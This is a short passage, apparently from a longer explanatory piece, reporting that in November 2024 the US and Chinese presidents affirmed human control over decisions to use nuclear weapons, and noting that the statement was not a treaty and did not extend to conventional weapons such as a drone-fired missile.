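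In November 2024, President Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China publicly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and did not cover conventional weapons, such as the missile a drone might fire at Haddan.
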